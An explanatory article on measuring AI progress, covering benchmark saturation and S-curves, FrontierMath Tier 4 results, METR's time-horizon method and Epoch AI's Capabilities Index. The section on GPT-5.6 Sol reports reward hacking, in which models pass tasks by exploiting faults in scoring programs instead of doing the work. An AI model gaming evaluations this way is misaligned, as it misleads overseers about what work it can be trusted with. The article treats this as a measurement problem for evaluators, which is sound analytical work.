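# Exponential trends in AI capability and the limits of single benchmarks

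## Benchmarks, saturation and growth curves: the basics

Progress in artificial intelligence is hard to measure, and people who follow the field disagree about which evidence to rely on. Many rely on the latest result, such as a new model's test score or a mistake it makes in public. Others plot the results of many models over many years and rely on the trend. They usually add that no single score should change anyone's view of the trend much, and that the trend is exponential, meaning that AI capability has multiplied by a roughly constant factor over each equal period.

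Chatbots' well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry" in 2023 was real, but it was almost useless for predicting the next three years of progress in mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 scored 55% on a test of grade-school word problems, compared with 60% for a group of children aged nine to twelve. By 2023, when chatbots were still making the strawberry mistake, the same test was easy for OpenAI's best model. Mint reports that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems in mathematics.

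In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the best-known trend charts badly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research work. He bases this on figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

A *model* in this field is a trained program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given date. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model gets right, so the score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. (On a multiple-choice test with four options the practical floor is 25%, which is what guessing earns.)

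A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GSM8K, a grade-school math test released in 2021, lasted about two years before top models passed 90%, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. Some earlier benchmarks saturated faster. In a 2023 retrospective, Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model software, reported that models saturated GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, within a year of its introduction. Its replacement, SuperGLUE, was meant to last longer but saturated even faster.

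The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is a harder test, but scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so the two cannot be joined into a long trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* centres on this problem. It is also hard to predict progress in one skill from the curve for another. Someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have made a fair guess at the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

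### Why steady progress looks like a leap and then a halt

A benchmark can only rank models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts it this way: a bad model scores 0% and so does a dreadful one, while a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Between the extremes the score rises with ability. A plot of score against ability is therefore an *S-curve*, which starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. (Other names are "sigmoid" and, for one common form, "logistic curve".)

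A worked example makes the consequence plain. It needs one piece of mathematics, the *log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. If p is the share of tasks that a model gets right, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model that gets half the tasks right has log-odds of ln(1) = 0. One that gets 80% right succeeds four times for every failure, so its log-odds are ln(4), or about 1.39. Unlike the percentage, the log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

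Now let ability rise by exactly 3 log-odds with every generation of models.

| Generation | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% | |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 45 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 4.5 |

The pace of improvement is constant throughout this table, but the test makes it look uneven. The scores show models that can barely do the task, then two enormous jumps, then a halt. Someone who watched only the scores might mistakenly conclude at generation 2 that the task is beyond AI, and at generation 5 that progress has stopped.

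A benchmark is useful over a wider range of capability if its tasks vary widely in difficulty, because scores then rise more gradually. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do nearly all of them, and the score rises quickly from low to high. For this reason, Epoch's statistical model of benchmark scores gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty.

The example depends on the assumption that ability rises steadily, but nobody observes ability directly. A flat line at 99% is as compatible with models that have stopped improving as with models that have improved a great deal, because the test can no longer measure the difference. A saturated benchmark is therefore evidence of neither a slowdown nor continued growth.

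### FrontierMath Tier 4

The clearest recent case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch released it in November 2024, when GSM8K and similar tests had become too easy to separate the best models. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that leading models solved under 2% of the problems at first, and that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might take AI several years to solve.

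In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by spending weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. A model may reason at length and run code, but it must submit a short program that returns the answer, and it gets no partial credit. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

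The best score at launch was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives a more exact figure of 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, and reports that most leading models scored zero. The record then rose as follows.

| Date | Model or developer | Score | Log-odds | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | −2.7 | original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 | original |
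| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | −1.5 | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 | original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 | original |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 48% (claimed) | −0.1 | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 | corrected |

Epoch AI ran the tests behind most of these figures itself. Three of its pages are the sources for the 13% (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), the 31% and the earlier record of 19% (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and the 38% (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The 48% is weaker evidence because it was Google DeepMind's own claim, and Tech Jacks Solutions advised readers at the time not to treat it as a record until Epoch had released an independent evaluation. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is from Epoch, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude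 Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last figure is from the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

In fourteen months, the record score on Tier 4 rose from the bottom of the S-curve, where AI could solve almost none of the problems, to the top. The rise was about 6.4 log-odds, or slightly more than two steps of the worked example. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

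This table is only a rough guide to the pace of progress, though. The biggest jump, from 48% to 88% in about a month, coincides with a change in the problem set. On 12 June 2026 Epoch published a new version after an audit found errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists twelve corrected problems and seven deleted ones, which left 43. Since nineteen of the fifty original problems were faulty in some way, even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100% on the old set. Some unknown part of the jump therefore comes from fixing the test. Testing conditions had also changed earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records in its change log that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with per problem, because they kept running into the limit.

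The scores are also coarse. Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and tests on the rest, so the original set had 48 scored problems, each worth about two percentage points. Epoch reported Gemini 3 Pro's score as 19%, plus or minus 6 points. When it ran GPT-5 Pro twice, the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. A lead of two or three points on a test of this size is very weak evidence that one model is better.

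Another worry is that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and could in principle have trained on them. The results up to early 2026 do not suggest that it did. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

A benchmark can measure little further improvement once scores are near the maximum. The corrected set has 41 scored problems, and a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers, so the next model can gain at most one more, however much better it is.

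So Epoch has moved on to harder problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 questions in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two. The same model scored about 98% on one mathematics benchmark and 3% on another within the same month. Seen alone, the first score could lead a reader to overestimate AI's mathematical ability and the second to underestimate it, because neither shows how hard the test was.

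### Doubling times and open-ended measures

Exponential growth has a constant *doubling time*, the time in which the quantity doubles. To turn a doubling time into a yearly growth factor, count how many doublings fit into twelve months:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months).

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. One that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8. After five years, the first has grown by a factor of about 380 and the second by about 33,000, so even a modest change in the estimated doubling time greatly changes the forecast.

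A doubling time can also be calculated from total growth. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Second Thoughts gives this as about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for the best model six years later, a 1,500-fold increase. Since 2^10.6 is about 1,500, the horizon doubled between ten and eleven times in 72 months, or about once every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months.

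Charts of such growth normally use a *log scale*, an axis on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1 minute to 10 takes up the same space as the step from 10 minutes to 100. On an ordinary axis, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to judge by eye whether its growth rate has changed. On a log scale, it is a straight line. A steeper stretch means a shorter doubling time, and a downward bend means the growth rate has fallen, even if the quantity is still rising.

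A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long. If the best model scores 5% on a benchmark and the score doubles every four months, it would pass 100% in a little over 17 months, which is impossible. Far below the ceiling, however, a score can look exponential for a while. In the worked example, the score rises nineteenfold from generation 1 to generation 2 and about tenfold in the next step, but then it not quite doubles, and after that it rises by only a twentieth. Someone who had only the early points could easily mistake the start of an S-curve for an exponential.

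A claim that AI capability grows exponentially needs a measure without a built-in maximum. Task length, measured in working time, is one such measure, since a task can always be longer. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model and has no fixed upper limit.

Even with the ceiling removed, the shape of the growth curve depends on the unit. In the worked example, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) multiply by about 20 at every step, from 1 to 20 to even, then to 20 to 1 and 400 to 1. For the same models on the same test, the odds grow exponentially, the log-odds grow in a straight line and the percentage follows an S-curve. Choosing which of these to call "capability" requires an argument beyond arithmetic.

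An open-ended unit also has a practical limit, because it still needs real tasks at its upper end, and those run out just as FrontierMath's problems did. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original collection. The full title of METR's account of that work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

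## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

In early 2025, AI models were improving quickly on tests but still could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR suggested in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this was because AI *agents* (models that use tools and work through a task step by step) struggled to string many steps together, even though they seemed to have most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

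An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The ability to recover therefore matters a great deal, and it has improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) examines 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. o1 most often failed by giving up too early, although its failures came on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

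If long tasks are hard for this reason, their length is a natural measure of difficulty.

### From test runs to a time horizon

The same paper by Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's method, using 170 tasks of very different lengths. Five of them illustrate the range.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of system commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
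| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data files to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

The tasks came from three collections. METR wrote 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, because older models fail at almost anything longer. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A computer can score every task.

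METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and together they made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the first time and half the second. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length.

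Next, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, inside a harness that gave the model tools and managed its steps. METR counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, it set the pass mark at roughly human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts only three times as much as a single unrelated task.

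The last step was to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This function converts log-odds into a probability, so the expression inside the outer brackets is the log-odds of success. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

When a task's length t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, so a larger β means success falls off faster on longer tasks.

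Most statistical models of tests estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR's curve instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, so it only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They generally are, and Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. The fit is weaker between the single-step tasks and the HCAST tasks of a minute or more, where success rates drop abruptly.

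METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The original fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve of the model's success rate against task length.

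The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times as long as 27 minutes, or about 3.4 doublings. Over those 3.4 doublings, the model's log-odds fall from 1.39 (80% success) to 0 (50% success). So

β = 1.39 / 3.4 ≈ 0.41.

Putting that back into the formula gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
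| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve for Opus 4.5 is very flat. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only about a third, so the model should still complete some 20-hour tasks and fail at some 10-minute ones. The models in the original paper had steeper curves, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with almost eleven times shorter for Opus 4.5. As The Decoder pointed out, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so the record came from better results on longer tasks. It was therefore much less impressive for someone who needed a reliable assistant.

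A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate precisely. If Opus 4.5's true success rate on tasks of about ten hours were 50% instead of 40%, and the rest of the curve shifted to match, the horizon would be 9 hours 38 minutes, double the current estimate.

The same formula shows why METR does not publish 99% horizons. Opus 4.5's would be about seven seconds, far shorter than most tasks in the suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, explains that a trustworthy figure would need many more tasks, most of them very short. The figure would also be far more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model cannot score above 99%.

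### What a horizon means

A five-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would need, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and often get it right on the first try.

A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of five-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Its average success rate was around 50%, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people predicts average success well, but leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard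 for a model.

A long task has parts that depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each fix reveals a new problem. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

The horizon also depends on whose working time it is measured in. METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small set of real issues from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At those ratios, a maintainer would need between 17 minutes and an hour for a job that takes a newcomer five hours, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over five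 hours of an experienced employee's work.

A time horizon applies only to the kind of work that METR tests, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons there differ in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model has no single time horizon.

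### The record from 2019 to 2026

The horizons of some well-known models show how far the measure has risen.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
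| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The GPT-2 figure is from Kwa and colleagues. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Mythos Preview figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the others are from a recalculation that METR published in January 2026. The horizon grew about 21,600-fold from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or a little over fourteen doublings.

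As of its May 2026 update, METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because test runs crash, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious results.

The numbers in the table also do not all come from the same test. In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

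The new suite changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
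| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Almost all of these changes are within the original margins of error, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated speed of AI progress by about a fifth.

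METR switched testing software at the same time and measured the effect separately. On the original tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. The average effect over many tasks and models was small, and METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

It re-ran only 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. Any line from 2019 to 2026 therefore combines results from at least two suites.

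In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake involving *regularization*, a penalty that stops the fit from producing extreme values when there is little data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the effect at up to 20% for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. A penalty on β flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. That would explain why the strongest models' estimates changed most.

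### Why the newest values are so uncertain

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy" and said he was not exaggerating.

The main reason is a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could help locate its limit. The problem was predictable, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report*.

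More long tasks make the estimates more precise. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, and its upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. With TH1.1, that ratio fell to 2.3. But models kept improving, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR calculates these intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws a new sample of task families, tasks and runs from its data, with repeats allowed, recalculates the horizon, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results. This is a good way to find out how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. But it takes the length of each task as given, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1. The lengths of the other 26 are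 estimates, some of them little more than informed guesses.

Even the measured times could be too short or too long. METR counts only successful attempts, and on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks people succeeded in just 286 of 558. Someone who gave up after six hours might have needed ten, so leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need.

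*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

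If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor. On a log scale, this lifts the whole line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument in 2025, saying they were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

However, only errors that affect all lengths equally leave the slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would bend or tilt the line, and this is quite possible because the times for the long tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong as well. The available data could not settle whether this happened.

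### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

Handling cheated runs is routine data cleaning for most models, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

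The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

Counting cheated runs as failures seems fair to anyone who wants to know what work a model can be trusted with, since a model that cheats has not done the job. But the model may well have been able to do the job honestly, in which case the failing mark understates its ability. Leaving out the cheated runs avoids that judgement, but the remaining tasks may be the ones on which honest work was easier.

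METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. Only the lowest is under the 16-hour limit METR had announced a month earlier. The longest task in the original suite took 30 hours, so horizons of 71 and 270 hours are far beyond anything METR had tested in 2025. They depend on the fitted curve keeping the same shape at lengths where there was little or no data. It would be a mistake to cite 270 hours as evidence of a sudden acceleration, or 11.3 hours as evidence that progress had stalled after Opus 4.6.

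### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks with TH2, the suite of much longer tasks in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that the update also added more open-ended tasks. METR found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on research tasks that require judgement than on coding.

Longer tasks make it possible to find the limits of stronger models again, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. The lengths of the new tasks are largely estimates, probably because timing people is expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the original suite, and the failures took as long as the successes, METR would have to pay for around 1,000 hours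 of skilled labour to time that one task. That is about 40% of the human time spent on all 170 original tasks.

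## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark scores, which avoids the expense of timing people. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, public leaderboards and the companies that make the models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the index. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five authors. This matters because the index ranks Google's models against its competitors'. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index, and its code is public.

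The method is adapted from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. If enough students have taken two of the exams, their results show how much harder one is than the other.

### How overlapping scores produce one scale

Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues infer the difficulties from the scores, together with the abilities and slopes.

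Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, have taken an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 50% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0, X's ability is also 0, because X scores 50% on it. Y scores 88% on the same test, a log-odds of 2, so Y's ability is 2. Y scores 12% on the hard test, a log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty is 2 higher than Y's ability, or 4. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so Z's ability is also 4.

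Z comes out 4 log-odds ahead of X, even though the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are σ(4), or 98%, for Z on the easy test and 2% for X on the hard one.

The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If faulty questions had pulled Y's score on the hard test down from 27% to 12%, the true gap between X and Z would be 3 instead of 4. Real data are safer because many models have usually taken both benchmarks, but a new benchmark with few results has much the same problem as the hard test here.

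The ability estimates also depend on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, Y's log-odds of −2 would put the test's difficulty 4 above Y's ability, and Z would have an ability of 6. Slopes therefore have to be estimated from the data. If two models differ by 1 in log-odds on one test and by 2 on another, the second test is twice as steep.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, it needs only about 13. WeirdML can therefore rank a much wider range of models, while ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

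### The data and the choice of units

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They left out any model with three scores or fewer, because it would do little to connect the benchmarks.

From these scores they estimated 253 numbers: an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, except for two values that they had to choose themselves. They had to choose two because the data can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope.

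The paper sets the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each additional unit of ability therefore raises the log-odds of a model's expected WinoGrande score by 1. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores can be compared, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

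Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, including chess puzzles, graduate-level science questions, software engineering and freelance work. It also reports scores for 264 models, none released before 2023.

Epoch adjusts some scores before fitting. On multiple-choice tests, it counts the score that guessing would earn as zero. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. For example, the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had so many faulty problems that Epoch treats a score of 60% as perfect and 38% as about 63%. If a model has several results on the same benchmark, such as from different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the best one.

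### How well the method predicts scores

A single number per model is a drastic simplification. To test it, Ho and colleagues divided their scores into ten parts, hid one part at a time and predicted it from the other nine. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to predict which of two similar models will do better on a given test.

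Some of that 86% comes from easily predicted differences between benchmarks, such as models doing worse on FrontierMath than on grade-school arithmetic. Differences between models on the same benchmark are harder to predict. The fitted model explained an average of 71% of this variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the fit included those same scores.

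A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the hidden scores as well as the S-curve did, so the data do not show exactly how scores depend on ability. The claim that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

The results depend little on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median estimate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

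They also checked whether companies had inflated their models' measured abilities by training for well-known tests. Measured abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies quote in their own publications than on other benchmarks, a gap of between two and three months of progress at the average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

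Predicting future models tests whether the trend continues as well as whether the scale is sound. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's best models. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard case because it fell just before the spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every record-setting model in the following year was a reasoning model.

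The method's predictions are least accurate where companies have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Very hard new benchmarks cause a different problem. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the test is hard but give little idea how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

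The weighting of benchmarks is also partly accidental. The method uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but these are unpublished for many benchmarks.

The scale's results also differ from many users' impressions of recent progress. People were generally less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But in a version of the analysis that includes older models, the step to GPT-5 is larger, at about 1.0 units compared with 0.6 for the step to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 seemed less of a leap because so many notable models had come out since GPT-4. They also warn that the estimates for early models rest on little data, so users may have been right.

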